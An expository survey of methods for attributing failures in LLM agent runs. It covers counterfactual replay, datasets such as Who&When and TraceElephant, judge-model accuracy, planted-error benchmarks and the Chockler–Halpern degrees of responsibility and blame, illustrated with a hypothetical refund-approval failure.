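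Li and colleagues built a test for methods that separate an agent's contribution from external causes. The agent's first action takes it down one of two branches. On the first branch, its last action decides whether it gets a reward, and on the second, a coin toss decides. A correct method gives the last action no credit on the coin-toss branch, and gives the first action more credit when that action leads to the branch where skill matters. Of the methods they compared, only their own, based on Shapley values, did both. When used to train agents, it beat the older methods on rewards with added random noise, but several older methods did at least as well without the noise.

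GRPO, a common training method for language models, gives every token in a run the same credit, based on how the run's score compares with a baseline from other attempts at the same task. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) objects that this baseline reflects the agent's prospects only at the start of the run, though they change with every step. Many newer methods estimate what each turn contributed. According to the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), one of them replaces a turn with a set default and generally has a language model estimate how the run would have gone, without rerunning it. That may be good enough for training, but an investigator would be relying on an untested estimate.

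In *Same Luck, Different Choice*, Surio, Engel and colleagues (2026) rerun an agent that answers questions by searching a document collection. They change one of its decisions and replay the rest of the run with the same random numbers. They tie these numbers to the turn and line of the text, so an added word misaligns the two runs only until the next line. With fresh random numbers, 21.7 percent of decisions got credit when they deserved blame, or the reverse. Reusing the numbers reduced this to 6.9 percent. A small model trained this way answered 42.7 percent of questions correctly on average, compared with 37.4 percent when trained with GRPO.

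Surio and colleagues prove that sharing the random numbers makes the estimate more precise without changing the average credit. The credit for a single run still depends on how the random numbers are used to generate the text. The method also needs tools that always return the same answer to the same request, as a fixed document collection does but a supplier's clerk does not.

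## Which step of a run decided the failure

Rerunning an agent from one of its decisions shows what difference that decision made. After a failed run, developers usually want to know which step to look at first. Researchers call this the decisive step, but they define it in several ways, so the same run can have a different decisive step under each definition.

Suppose a customer wants a refund for an order placed 45 days ago, and the shop accepts returns for only 30 days. The run has five steps:

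1. The support agent looks up the order and reads the date correctly.
2. It writes that loyal customers have 60 days to return goods. The shop has no such rule.
3. It drafts a refund request that cites the rule.
4. A checking agent, whose job is to compare requests with the shop's policy, approves the request.
5. The support agent calls the refund tool, and the shop loses the money.

### Three definitions of the decisive step

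Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, call a mistake decisive if replacing it with a correct action would turn the failure into a success. If several mistakes qualify, they take the earliest:

t* = min { t : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0 }

Here τ is the run, Z is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, and τ⁽ᵗ⁾ is the run with the mistake at step t corrected. Correcting either step 2 or step 4 would have saved the shop's money, so step 2, the earlier of the two, is decisive.

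Under this definition, correcting a step also means adjusting the later actions "to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this makes almost any early slip decisive. If the agent had misspelled the customer's name at step 1, we could fix the spelling, make every later action correct and save the money. The annotators who labelled the 184 failures in the accompanying dataset, Who&When, sensibly looked for the most severe mistakes instead. They were still unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their labels.

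Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model read 88 of these runs and mark where the error first entered. In 37 of them, it marked a point before the step labelled decisive. The two labels could both be right, because correcting the earliest error might not have saved the run. But the annotators read the runs without rerunning them, so nobody knows whether it would have.

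*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the TraceElephant dataset, defines the decisive step as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable, taking into account who was supposed to catch the error. In one example, an agent invents a fact and a verifier misses it two steps later. The paper attributes the failure to the verifier's step because the system could still recover until then. By this definition, step 4 decided the refund.

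In Causal Agent Replay, Shah looks for the last step at which letting the agent choose again still changes the outcome, and calls it the point of commitment. If the checking agent would sometimes reject the request on another try, and the tool call always follows an approval, this is also step 4. But small changes to the agents are enough to separate the definitions:

| Change to the example | Who&When | TraceElephant | Causal Agent Replay |
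|---|---|---|---|
| None | step 2 | step 4 | step 4 |
| The support agent sometimes backs out at step 5 | step 2 | step 4 | step 5 |
| The checker approves such requests every time | step 2 | step 4 | step 2 |
| The checker always approves, and the support agent always invents the rule | step 2 | step 4 | none |

The TraceElephant column follows the rule about roles. Chen and colleagues also give a formal version, in which failure is inevitable once every feasible continuation of the run fails. That version doesn't mention roles, so if the checker always approves, failure is already inevitable after step 2, whatever the checker's job was. If "feasible" includes every continuation with even a tiny probability, failure is hardly ever inevitable before the final action.

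Other definitions fall between these. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* looks for the first unrecoverable error, which here is the approval at step 4. *SearchAuditor* (2026) looks for the point where the run becomes set on a path to failure and later errors mostly continue along it. Step 2 fits that definition better.

These definitions suit different repairs, so I don't think one is right and the others wrong. To stop the support agent from inventing rules, its developers need to know the step where the false rule entered. The role-based definition identifies the component that didn't do its job, which is useful when different teams maintain different agents. The point of commitment shows how late a safeguard could have worked by asking the agent to reconsider. After step 4, it would have had to block the payment itself.

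The choice often matters in practice. Across 95 failed runs, Wang and colleagues found that the error typically entered 18 percent of the way through. In 72 percent of the runs, something in the log contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88 percent of those cases no agent acted on the contradiction. In these systems, at least, agents usually made an early error and then missed a chance to recover.

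### Causal Agent Replay as an algorithm

Shah treats a run as a structural causal model and provides five ways to intervene on a step. After each intervention, the agent decides everything downstream again.

- **Resample:** let the same agent choose again, with nothing changed.
- **Action:** force a particular action.
- **Observation:** replace what a tool returned.
- **Context:** edit the history that the agent sees.
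- **Policy:** let another model take over from this step.

An engineer could use the context intervention to delete the sentence about loyal customers, or the policy intervention to see whether a stronger model would have caught the error at step 4. To find the point of commitment, the program uses only resampling:

1. Restore exactly what the agent saw before step k, including its instructions, the descriptions of its tools and all earlier messages.
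2. Resample step k and let the run continue to the end. Do this K times.
3. Calculate the share of reruns that end badly and how far it differs from the original run, with a confidence interval for each.
4. Repeat this for every step.
5. Choose the latest step for which the interval around the difference excludes zero.

The intervals matter because K is usually small. The program uses Wilson intervals for the share of reruns that end badly, since these work reasonably well for small samples. If 10 of 20 reruns end badly, the 95 percent interval runs from 30 to 70 percent. If all 20 end badly, it runs from 84 to 100 percent.

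The last instruction deals with the confound that resampling a step also resamples every random step after it. Suppose the support agent, when resampled, invents the rule 40 percent of the time, and the checker approves a request based on that rule 50 percent of the time. The other steps follow automatically, and there is no refund without the invented rule.

| Step resampled | Reruns that lose the money | Reduction from the original run |
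|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 80 points |
| 2 | 20% | 80 points |
| 3 | 50% | 50 points |
| 4 | 50% | 50 points |
| 5 | 100% | 0 points |

Step 1 appears to matter as much as step 2, although the agent did nothing wrong at step 1. Its apparent effect comes entirely from steps 2 and 4 being redone after it. Step 3 gets its effect from step 4 in the same way. We therefore can't locate the cause by the size of the effect. If we instead pick the latest step with an effect, we get step 4, because redoing a step after the checker has approved the request no longer helps.

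The step this rule selects can change with the number of reruns, even if the agents' behavior doesn't. With an ordinary 95 percent bootstrap interval, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the results, the interval excludes zero only if at least four reruns avoid the loss. If the support agent would back out at step 5 one time in ten, 20 reruns will usually produce about two such cases, and the rule will select step 4. With 100 reruns there will be about ten, and the rule will select step 5.

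### Tests with a known answer

Shah tested the program on artificial models with planted causes. In a three-step model where the middle step decided the outcome, resampling correctly identified that step and found no significant effect after it.

On the simulated two-step failure described earlier, resampling over-counted, while the program's Shapley estimator gave shares of 0.44 and 0.45, close to the exact values. To save time, the estimator samples the orders in which steps can join and pairs each order with its reverse.

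These tests show that the arithmetic works, but they couldn't reveal a weakness of the Shapley option in runs like the shop's. When the estimator holds step 5 at its actual action, the refund goes out whatever happens earlier. With the probabilities above, step 5 therefore gets 0.375 out of a total of 0.8, more than any other step, although it only carries out an approved request. Step 4 gets 0.175, and steps 2 and 3 get 0.125 each. Blaming the tool call is the error that Shah warns against. An investigator can avoid this by leaving out steps that follow automatically. Steps 2 and 4 then get 0.45 and 0.35.

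### How much each step lost

The same reruns can show where a run lost its chance of success. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, restart an agent from many points in its own failed run and estimate V(hₜ), the probability that it succeeds after the first t steps. The drop at step t is

Δₜ = V(hₜ₋₁) − V(hₜ)

and the step with the largest drop is decisive. In the refund run, the chance of avoiding the loss starts at 80 percent, falls to 50 at step 2 and to zero at step 4. Step 4 is decisive again, with five eighths of the total drop, but step 2 keeps the other three eighths. Steps 1, 3 and 5 get nothing. Subtracting neighbouring values removes the confound without discarding the information about step 2.

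Shen and colleagues also define a point of no return, which is nearly the same as Shah's point of commitment but requires stronger evidence. Causal Agent Replay selects step 4 when reruns from step 5 show no significant effect, which can happen simply because there are too few reruns. Shen and colleagues instead require enough failed restarts to be confident that the chance of success is below 15 percent. After 24 failures in a row, the upper bound on that chance is about 10 percent.

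They applied this to 47 failed runs of a coding agent on real software problems. In one run, the chance of success fell from 9 in 32 to 0 in 32 when the agent searched for the wrong class in the code. Decisive steps tend to look unremarkable, and 81 percent of them only read something. The point of no return typically came six steps after the decisive step.

In 30 of the 47 runs, however, no single step accounted for half of the loss. These agents lost their chances gradually, so asking which step was decisive has no correct answer. When Shen and colleagues simulated their procedure on the measured curves, it found the exact step only 28 percent of the time. The curves are still useful for deciding when to restart a run. They estimate that restarting when a fresh attempt had clearly better prospects would have raised the success rate on these tasks from 44 to 57 percent.

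### Replacing a step with a better one

Resampling a step tests whether the same agent would have avoided the failure if it had chosen again. Other methods replace the step with a corrected one to test whether a better action would have saved the run. The results differ most for habitual mistakes, which resampling can't reveal because the agent repeats them. If the support agent always invents the 60-day rule, resampling produces the same error each time, but substituting the real rule prevents the loss.

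*AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) automates the Who&When definition. A model reads the failed run, the error messages and the correct solution. Starting from the first step, it proposes a small correction to each step in turn, and the system reruns everything after the corrected step. The first step whose correction leads to success is the decisive one. The system also corrupts a step in successful runs and, if the run then fails, labels that step decisive.

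The procedure runs each correction only once, so a run can succeed by chance even when the correction had no effect. In the refund run, restarting from step 1 avoids the loss 80 percent of the time even if the correction changes nothing, so the search would usually stop there, before it reached the invented rule. Comparing the correction with reruns of the original action, as Canale and Soulis do with their placebo, would show how often the loss is avoided without the correction.

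*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) tests every step except the last and tries three corrections for each. A step scores 1 if any of the three leads to success, and 0 otherwise. The method then selects the successful correction that changes the fewest words, which helps when repairing the agent. For attribution, allowing three attempts makes a step more likely to score 1 by chance if later steps are random. Step 1 of the refund run would get a score of 1 over 99 percent of the time. A score of 0 is also hard to interpret, because the model may not have generated the right correction.

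Bonagiri and colleagues repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs this way, but they executed the corrected version only for programming tasks. For mathematics and web research, a language model predicted or graded the outcome. They also gave the right answer to the model writing the corrections, with an instruction not to use it directly. When they removed the answer, the share of proposed corrections that worked fell from 63 to 41 percent on a set of hard web questions and from 65 to 59 percent on medical ones. There was no such fall in mathematics or programming. Some of the web corrections therefore probably relied on knowledge the agent didn't have, which makes them weak evidence of what it should have done at the time.

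A successful correction doesn't show that the original step was wrong. Looking up the order in step 1 was sensible, but replacing that step with "pass this customer to a human" would also have prevented the refund. In *TrajAudit* (2026), people marked the decisive steps in coding runs, wrote corrections without looking at the reference solution, and resumed the agent. The paper concludes that the results support the view that a marked step lies on a causal path to the failure, but don't prove that it is the only cause.

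Even a good correction to one step may not save a long run. Chen and colleagues found that many failures come from problems in the design of the whole system, so they changed the input of a suspected step and checked only the next three steps. This test can show that a correction improves the agent's behaviour nearby, but not that the step decided the failure.

### Limits of replay

Replay takes a lot of compute. Resampling each step of a 30-step run 20 times takes 600 partial reruns, and Shen and colleagues used an average of 331 per failure. Testing only a few suspected steps reduces the number of reruns. *DoVer* (2025) starts with hypotheses based on the log and tests them by editing the messages of the agent that coordinates the others. *REFLECT* also tests a suspected step, then uses the result to revise its diagnosis. *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces*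 (2026) trains a small program on past replays to rank the events most likely to matter. The ranking takes milliseconds, while one replay takes seconds to minutes, but it only predicts what a replay would find.

Models run by commercial providers often don't reproduce their outputs exactly, even when they are set to choose the most probable token. The programmer Simon Willison quotes an explanation from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab that the number of requests a server processes together changes with demand, which slightly alters the calculations. Shah therefore reports how often a replay reproduces the original action. A model on the investigator's own machine, handling one request at a time with a fixed random seed, reproduced it every time.

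Tools with real effects are a more serious obstacle. Wang and colleagues point out that a restored agent may send a payment again. Payment systems normally use a key to recognize a repeated request, but an agent that writes its request afresh may produce a different key. Shah's demonstrations therefore use simulated tools, and *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) calls for isolation or an emulator when services are live or actions are irreversible. The simulation also has to answer requests that the agent never made in the original run. For example, if the support agent now asks a supplier about the order, the log contains no reply to play back.

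The agent's messages may not be enough to restore its situation. Liu and Li (2026), in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, note that snapshots of the environment are also needed because of hidden state and changing external services. Shen and colleagues worked under unusually good conditions, with software projects in sealed containers with no network access, but they could rebuild only 70 of the 94 runs they tried and excluded the others. Their findings therefore describe only failures that can be replayed, which may differ from the rest.

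Scoring errors can also change which step is identified as decisive. Bonagiri and colleagues checked a sample of the repairs that a language model had accepted on the two sets of web questions. Leaving out unclear cases, about 9 percent were wrong on one set and 14 percent on the other. Causal Agent Replay is especially sensitive to these errors because it selects the latest step with an effect. Even if choosing again at step 5 never helps, a judge that mistakes 5 percent of failures for successes would count about five rescues in 100 reruns, which is usually enough to make step 5 the point of commitment. Shah recommends scoring outcomes by fixed rules where possible. For the shop, that could mean checking the simulated payment record instead of asking a model whether the customer got a refund.

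## How well automated failure attribution works

Instead of replaying a failed run, one can give its log to a judge model and ask which agent and which step caused the failure, which takes much less compute. Researchers test this method by collecting failed runs, having people label the responsible agent and the decisive step, and counting how often a judge model gives the same answer.

### The first results

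The Who&When dataset contains 184 failures from 127 systems. In 126 of the failures, a program called Captain-Agent had assembled a team of agents for the task. The other 58 failures come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents. The tasks are practical questions that often require searching the web. Labelling the failures took three experts 84 hours.

Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, as the judge and tested three methods. In the first, the judge read the whole log at once. In the second, it read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake it found. In the third, it chose which half of the log contained the mistake, then repeated this on the chosen half. The figures below are averages across tests in which the judge was given the correct answer to the task and tests in which it wasn't.

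| Percentage correct | Agent, generated teams | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, generated teams | Step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1 | 12.0 | 19.1 | 4.2 |
| Whole log at once | 52.7 | 54.3 | 13.0 | 4.4 |
| One step at a time | 30.6 | 33.6 | 20.4 | 7.9 |
| Repeated halving | 37.1 | 44.0 | 20.3 | 6.9 |

Averaged over the two kinds of system, the best method for identifying the responsible agent was right 53.5 percent of the time. A different method was best at identifying the step, but it was right only 14.2 percent of the time, barely better than the 11.6 percent expected from guessing. Reading the whole log helps the judge compare agents, but the judge then tends to miss the exact step. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, all three methods identified the right step close to zero percent of the time.

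The methods are more useful for finding patterns across many failures. All three correctly identified Magentic-One's web-browsing agent as the one most often responsible.

### What the judge gets to read

The Who&When logs record what each agent wrote but not what it had read. If such a log shows a checking agent approving an improper refund, the judge can't tell whether the agent ignored the shop's policy or never received it. Chen and colleagues estimate that at least 21 percent of the Who&When failures are ones developers couldn't reliably attribute from such logs.

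Chen and colleagues therefore built TraceElephant, a dataset that includes the full input to every step, the agents' instructions and tools, and the means to rerun the system. Its 220 failures come from Captain-Agent, Magentic-One and SWE-Agent, a single agent for software tasks. The best judge that worked from the logs alone, a GPT-4o agent that could look up individual steps, named the right agent in 65.9 percent of failures and the right step in 30.3 percent. When the inputs and background information were removed, its accuracy fell to 54 percent for agents and 17 percent for steps, so incomplete logs explain part of the poor results on Who&When.

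Rerunning up to three suspected steps with changed inputs raised step accuracy only slightly, to 33.3 percent, which is about seven more correct answers in 220 failures. These figures assume that the judge is given the right answer to the task or told whether the software passed its tests. Without that information, step accuracy was 26.1 percent from the logs and 27.6 percent with reruns.

Early errors were the hardest to find in Magentic-One. The judge was correct on 8 percent of failures in the third with the earliest decisive steps, and on 52 percent in the third with the latest. Chen and colleagues suggest that an early planning error often becomes visible only when something fails much later.

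### Higher scores in 2026

Scores on Who&When have risen a lot since then. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes DuoTrace, a filter trained on successful runs. It ranks the steps of a failed run by how unusual they are and passes only the top fifth, plus directly connected steps, to a judge. In August 2026, an existing attribution method called CORRECT scored 72.3 percent for agents and 50.0 percent for steps on Who&When with this filter, compared with 62.5 and 41.9 percent without it.

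In October, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reported 72.3 and 52.7 percent on the same dataset in *Defa*. Their method, DeFA, first maps which steps use information from which others, then traces possible errors along those links. They also counted answers that were off by a few steps. The figures below are for GLM-5.2, which gave DeFA its best results of the three language models they tested.

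| Step accuracy on Who&When | Exact step | Within one step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 17.9% | 46.7% | 68.5% |
| DeFA | 52.7% | 57.1% | 71.7% |

DeFA's lead over the simple prompt shrinks from 35 points to 10 if an answer can be off by one step, and to 3 if it can be off by three. The simple prompt usually finds the right part of the log, so most of DeFA's advantage lies in choosing between neighbouring steps. The logs from generated teams average only about nine steps, so getting within three is fairly easy there. A developer who will read the surrounding steps anyway may not gain much from DeFA.

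In November, Luo, Ling and Fang (2026), in *CoLFA*, compared ten earlier methods more fairly by rerunning them under the same conditions. Their method works backwards from the final result through the handoffs between agents, so the judge reads in detail only the steps that seem to have contributed to that result. It beat the most accurate earlier method by 1.8 to 3.3 percentage points on both Who&When and LongRCA, a set of 1,140 failures averaging 156 steps. It also used 66 to 90 percent fewer tokens than that method, which may matter more in practice than the gain in accuracy.

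Newer models also identify the faulty step more often without any special method. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, asked several 2026 models to name the faulty step. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was right for 51 percent of the failures from generated teams and 36 percent of those from Magentic-One. GPT-4o, reading one step at a time, had earlier been right for 20 and 8 percent. The newer models' Magentic-One percentages are all multiples of 1/28, so they probably come from only 28 runs. This public dataset may also have been in the newer models' training data.

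### Disagreement among experts

These scores may have a limit, because people don't always agree on the right answer. Kim and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* using MP-Bench, a set of 289 runs of Captain-Agent teams and Magentic-One. Three paid experts independently read every run, marked each step they thought had led to the failure, and wrote what the agent should have done instead. They received no guidance on what a correct run would look like. If one expert expects an agent to search the web first and another accepts starting with code, they will blame different steps.

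Of the steps that at least one of the three experts marked, all three marked 16.2 percent, exactly two marked 27.8 percent, and just one marked 56.1 percent. Pairs of experts disagreed in up to about 60 percent of cases.

MP-Bench therefore has no single right answer. It ranks the steps of a run by how many experts marked them and compares this with a ranking from the judge model, which reads the run three times. The score ranges from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to the top steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the Magentic-One runs, where a random ranking scores 0.13, and 0.79 on the generated teams, where a random one scores 0.31. From results like these, In and colleagues conclude that the models are capable enough and that the low scores in earlier studies came from assuming a single right answer.

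That conclusion is too strong. The 60 percent is a share of marked steps, not of runs, and the experts could mark as many steps as they liked. They could agree on the worst mistake in every run and still disagree this often about the lesser ones. If they marked about six different steps per run between them, agreeing unanimously on one step per run would produce the 16.2 percent figure.

TraceElephant's annotators had to choose one step under a shared rule, and they agreed much more often. Chen and colleagues measured their agreement before any discussion with Krippendorff's alpha:

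α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The annotators reached 0.72 for agents and 0.64 for steps. If the calculation treats any two different steps as equally far apart, an alpha of 0.64 means that two annotators chose different steps 36 percent as often as they would by chance, so they agreed on the exact step at least 64 percent of the time. The best automated method matched the final labels only 33.3 percent of the time, and ambiguity can't explain most of a gap that large.

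The alpha values also have a weakness, because Chen and colleagues say they divided the runs among the three annotators but don't explain how many runs received more than one independent label. But progress on Who&When supports the same conclusion. Its labels still allow only one answer, and the best step accuracy has more than tripled since 2025, so the first judges must have been less accurate than the labels allowed.

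Scoring against one label will sometimes count a reasonable answer as wrong, as In and colleagues argue. But they changed the models, the runs and the scoring all at once, so their results don't show that this caused the low scores. To show that, they would have needed to score the same judges on the same runs in both ways.

### Guessing from position

Labels can also follow a pattern that makes them easy to guess without reading the run. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, examined failures of customer-service agents for an airline and a shop. They replayed each run to find the earliest action after which no later actions could achieve the goal. When there was no such action, the agent had usually given up, and they labelled the point where it did.

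Always choosing the last step as the cause was correct for 67, 88 and 96 percent of failures in three groups. GPT-4o, used as a judge, did worse because it tended to look for an earlier cause. In a larger set of 596 failures, replay confirmed a decisive step in only 66 (11.1 percent). For failures with a confirmed step, guessing by position is hardly better than chance.

The judges did poorly on these failures largely because of how the decisive step was defined. When Naagarajan and Streif told another judge, Mistral Small, that the decisive step is the point where the agent gives up, its accuracy rose from 41 to 85 percent on one group and from 5 to 31 percent on another, though it still did worse than the rule. This supports In and colleagues' view better than their own results do. A judge can understand a run well and still score badly without being told which definition the labels follow.

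A step's position is less informative about whether it caused the failure in Who&When. Blaming the first step is right for 16 percent of the failures from generated teams, and blaming the last is right for 12 percent of those from Magentic-One. With GPT-4o, Zhang and colleagues' three methods still scored no higher than 8.8 percent on the Magentic-One runs. A combination of two of them reached 12.3 percent, about the same as blaming the last step, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 reached 13.8 percent when it read one step at a time. Several later methods clearly beat both rules. Naagarajan and Streif recommend reporting how far a method exceeds the best position-based rule, which requires only the existing labels.

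### Planted errors

Some newer datasets avoid disputed labels by planting the error. In Who&When Pro, the researchers add an instruction to an agent's prompt at one step to make the agent go wrong, then let the run continue. Judges do much better on these runs. In a sample of 300 runs, DeFA named the right step 80.3 percent of the time, and GLM-5.2 did so 69.7 percent of the time when simply given the whole log.

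Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, tested whether a high score on such data requires any reasoning about the run. They trained a simple classifier on the words that agents use in their reasoning. It rates each step independently and picks the highest-rated one as the error. Two systems in the dataset record their reasoning. The classifier found the planted error in all 311 runs of the first, a text-game agent called ALFAgent, and in 95.2 percent of the 3,276 runs of the second, smolagents. GPT-4.1 found it in 58.8 percent of the ALFAgent runs.

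In one of those runs, the agent goes to put a book on the sofa although it hasn't found the book. A person would recognise the mistake from the previous step, where the agent notes that the book is still missing. The classifier can't compare steps, but it still picks the right one by relying on common words such as "already", "so" and "now". Xu and Gao couldn't determine whether these words reflect the mistake itself or how the researchers planted it.

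The ALFAgent runs contain a second cue. The agent's written reasoning stops right after the planted error, so blaming the last step with any reasoning is correct 99.7 percent of the time. Xu and Gao trained two small Qwen models on the labels, and these judges scored between 99.7 and 100 percent. They then had another model write plausible reasoning for all the later steps, which moved the cue to the end of the run but left the error where it was. The trained judges' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points.

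Most of the trained judges' losses must come from their reliance on the cue, rather than from the added text making the task harder. GPT-4.1 lost only 4 points when the text was added, and Claude Sonnet 5 lost 9. The word classifier, which can't see where the reasoning stops, also lost 9. The trained judges blamed steps after the real error, though they didn't usually follow the cue all the way to the final step. Xu and Gao would have missed the problem if they had checked only whether the answers moved with the cue.

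The judges without this training seem to rely on what the reasoning means. Removing the reasoning lowered their scores by 42 to 46 points, while rewording it at the faulty step made almost no difference to the two judges tested.

Planted errors also differ from errors agents make on their own. The AFTraj dataset contains both kinds, and Xu and Gao compared GPT-4.1 with a classifier that sees only the words of the current turn.

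| Correct step named | Planted errors | Natural failures | All 163 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word classifier | 65.7% | 20.0% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 54.5% | 50.3% |

The overall scores are equal only because the dataset contains about twice as many planted errors as natural failures. Part of the difference may come from the subject matter, since all the failures in programming tasks are planted. GPT-4.1 is clearly the better choice for a developer investigating real failures, but the overall scores don't show this.

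The scoring rule can also hide differences between methods. In a dataset called Aegis (unrelated to the earlier study of agents' environments), several agents may be at fault in one run. On a measure that gives partial credit, blaming every agent scores 49.2 percent and GPT-4.1 scores 50.0 percent. But GPT-4.1 names exactly the right set of agents in 20.7 percent of runs, compared with 1.5 percent for blaming every agent.

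*RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a more refined word-based method by comparing faulty steps with other steps from the same run. In use, the method scores each step on its own, except that it also checks for words the step shares with the task description. It identified the right step in 90.9 percent of the planted failures in Who&When Pro but only 27.1 percent of the natural failures in TraceElephant.

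The second figure is close to the 30.3 percent that Chen and colleagues achieved with a GPT-4o agent and full logs. The comparison is imperfect because Duan and colleagues trained their method on other TraceElephant failures, while the GPT-4o agent had no such training. Still, a method can score nearly 30 percent on natural failures without comparing any two steps of the run, so a similar score from a judge model is weak evidence that the model has traced how an error led to the failure.

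### Probes for the faulty step

A judge's internal activations might also contain information about the faulty step that doesn't reach its answer. To test this, Zheng and colleagues gave seven small open models the Who&When logs and recorded the models' activations at the end of each step. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier, on these activations to distinguish the labelled faulty steps from all others. On a new run, the probe scores every step and picks the one with the highest score.

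On the runs from generated teams, the probes found the right step 37 to 48 percent of the time, while the same models' answers were right 11 to 24 percent of the time with the best prompt for each. On the Magentic-One runs, the probes were right 18 to 29 percent of the time and the answers 4 to 18 percent. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models encode more information about the faulty step than their answers show.

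To bring this information into the answer, the researchers looked for attention heads (the parts of a model that pull in information from earlier text) that focus on the faulty step, and for others that strongly influence which step number the model writes. During a new run, they used a vote across the first group to pick a step, then adjusted the second group to favor that step's number. This gave every model higher step accuracy than its best prompt did. For a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, accuracy on generated teams rose from 14 to 30 percent.

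These results show that the activations contain information that helps predict the labels, but not that the models had worked out what caused the failure. The probes learned from labelled examples, which the prompted models didn't have, and the attention heads were also chosen using labels. A probe could therefore pick up the kind of wording or position cues that Xu and Gao's classifiers exploit. A fairer comparison would train a word classifier and a position rule on the same runs and measure how much the activations add. Claude Opus 5 had no training on the labels, but its prompted answers matched or beat every probe on both kinds of run.

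### Testing for causal reasoning

A high score shows that a judge's answers match the labels, but not how the judge reached them. To test whether the judge reasons about causes, researchers can change the run and check whether the judge's answer changes when it should. Xu and Gao moved or reworded cues but left the error in place, so a good judge's answer should have stayed the same. They didn't try removing the error while leaving the suspicious step as it was. In the run with the missing book, for example, researchers could edit the earlier steps so that the agent had found the book and was carrying it. Going to the sofa would then be correct, and a judge that compares steps should stop blaming that step. Xu and Gao also acknowledge that their rewording test can't show whether judges rely on the claims in the faulty step.

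A more practical test is whether a diagnosis helps repair the agent. Deng and colleagues fed DeFA's diagnoses into Trace2Skill, a program that turns lessons from past runs into written instructions for an agent. The agent's accuracy on new tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with Trace2Skill's own analysis. Each diagnosis named a step and explained what went wrong, so the gain may not come entirely from finding the right step. Giving Trace2Skill the same kind of explanation for a wrongly chosen step would show how much of it does.

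## Dividing responsibility among several agents

When a diagnosis finds several agents at fault for one failure, their operator will want to know how responsible each one is. Definitions of causation don't answer this, because they only sort events into causes and non-causes. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern made responsibility a matter of degree that depends on how close each act came to deciding the outcome.

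Their main example is an election with 11 voters. If the winner gets six votes and the loser five, each of the six could have changed the result alone. If the winner gets all 11, no single vote makes a difference. But if five of the other voters had switched sides, the count would have been 6 to 5, and the remaining votes for the winner would have been pivotal. An act's degree of responsibility is

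1 / (1 + k)

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the act. An act that isn't a cause has degree 0. At 6 to 5, k is 0 and each majority voter has degree 1. At 11 to 0, k is 5 and each voter has degree 1/6. At 1,001 to 0, the degree falls to 1/501.

When the shop's loss needed both a wrong decision and a wrong approval, each has a degree of responsibility of 1. When two agents request the same refund at the same instant, each request has degree 1/2. In the preemption case, where agent 2 would have paid a minute later, agent 2 has degree 0. Agent 1 has degree 1 if the analyst may suppose that agent 2 decides on a refund and still doesn't pay. If the analyst rules that out as too far-fetched, agent 2's decision has to change as well, and agent 1 has degree 1/2.

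These degrees don't add up to a fixed total. They sum to 6 for the six majority voters and to less than 2 for the 11 unanimous voters. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* warns that the measure doesn't behave like a probability. In one of its examples, a voter who controls eight votes and another who controls three both back the winner. The first has degree 1. The second has degree 1/2, because those three votes would be pivotal if the first voter split the eight evenly.

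According to *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016), the measure matches, at least qualitatively, how people allocate responsibility. For AI agents, it can assign each agent so little responsibility for a failure that none seems to be at fault. If 11 copies of one model all wrongly approve a payment, each vote has degree 1/6, and adding copies lowers it further. A faulty prompt that the copies share can still have degree 1, as with the two support agents.

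Chockler and Halpern say that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name than "degree of responsibility", and they give a case in which the size of a contribution also seems to matter. One person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on a porch, another dumps 100, and the porch collapses because it can bear only 999. Chockler and Halpern give each person a degree of 1/2 and suggest weighting acts by size. The 1/2 looks like a slip, because removing either pile would have saved the porch, so both people have degree 1 with or without the weights. The weights would matter if either pile had been enough by itself. If the porch could bear only 99 pounds, they would change the degrees from 1/2 each to 0.9 for the person who dumped 900 pounds and 0.1 for the other.

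### Blame and what the agent knew

The degree of responsibility takes all the facts of the case as given, but an agent has to act on what it knows at the time. Chockler and Halpern therefore define the blame for an act as its expected degree of responsibility:

blame = Σ P(s) × (degree of responsibility in s)

The sum runs over the situations s that the agent considered possible before it acted, and P(s) is the probability it gave to s. In the paper's example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. One rifle has a live bullet, and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has degree of responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but if each thinks the bullet is equally likely to be in any of the ten rifles, each has degree of blame 1/10.

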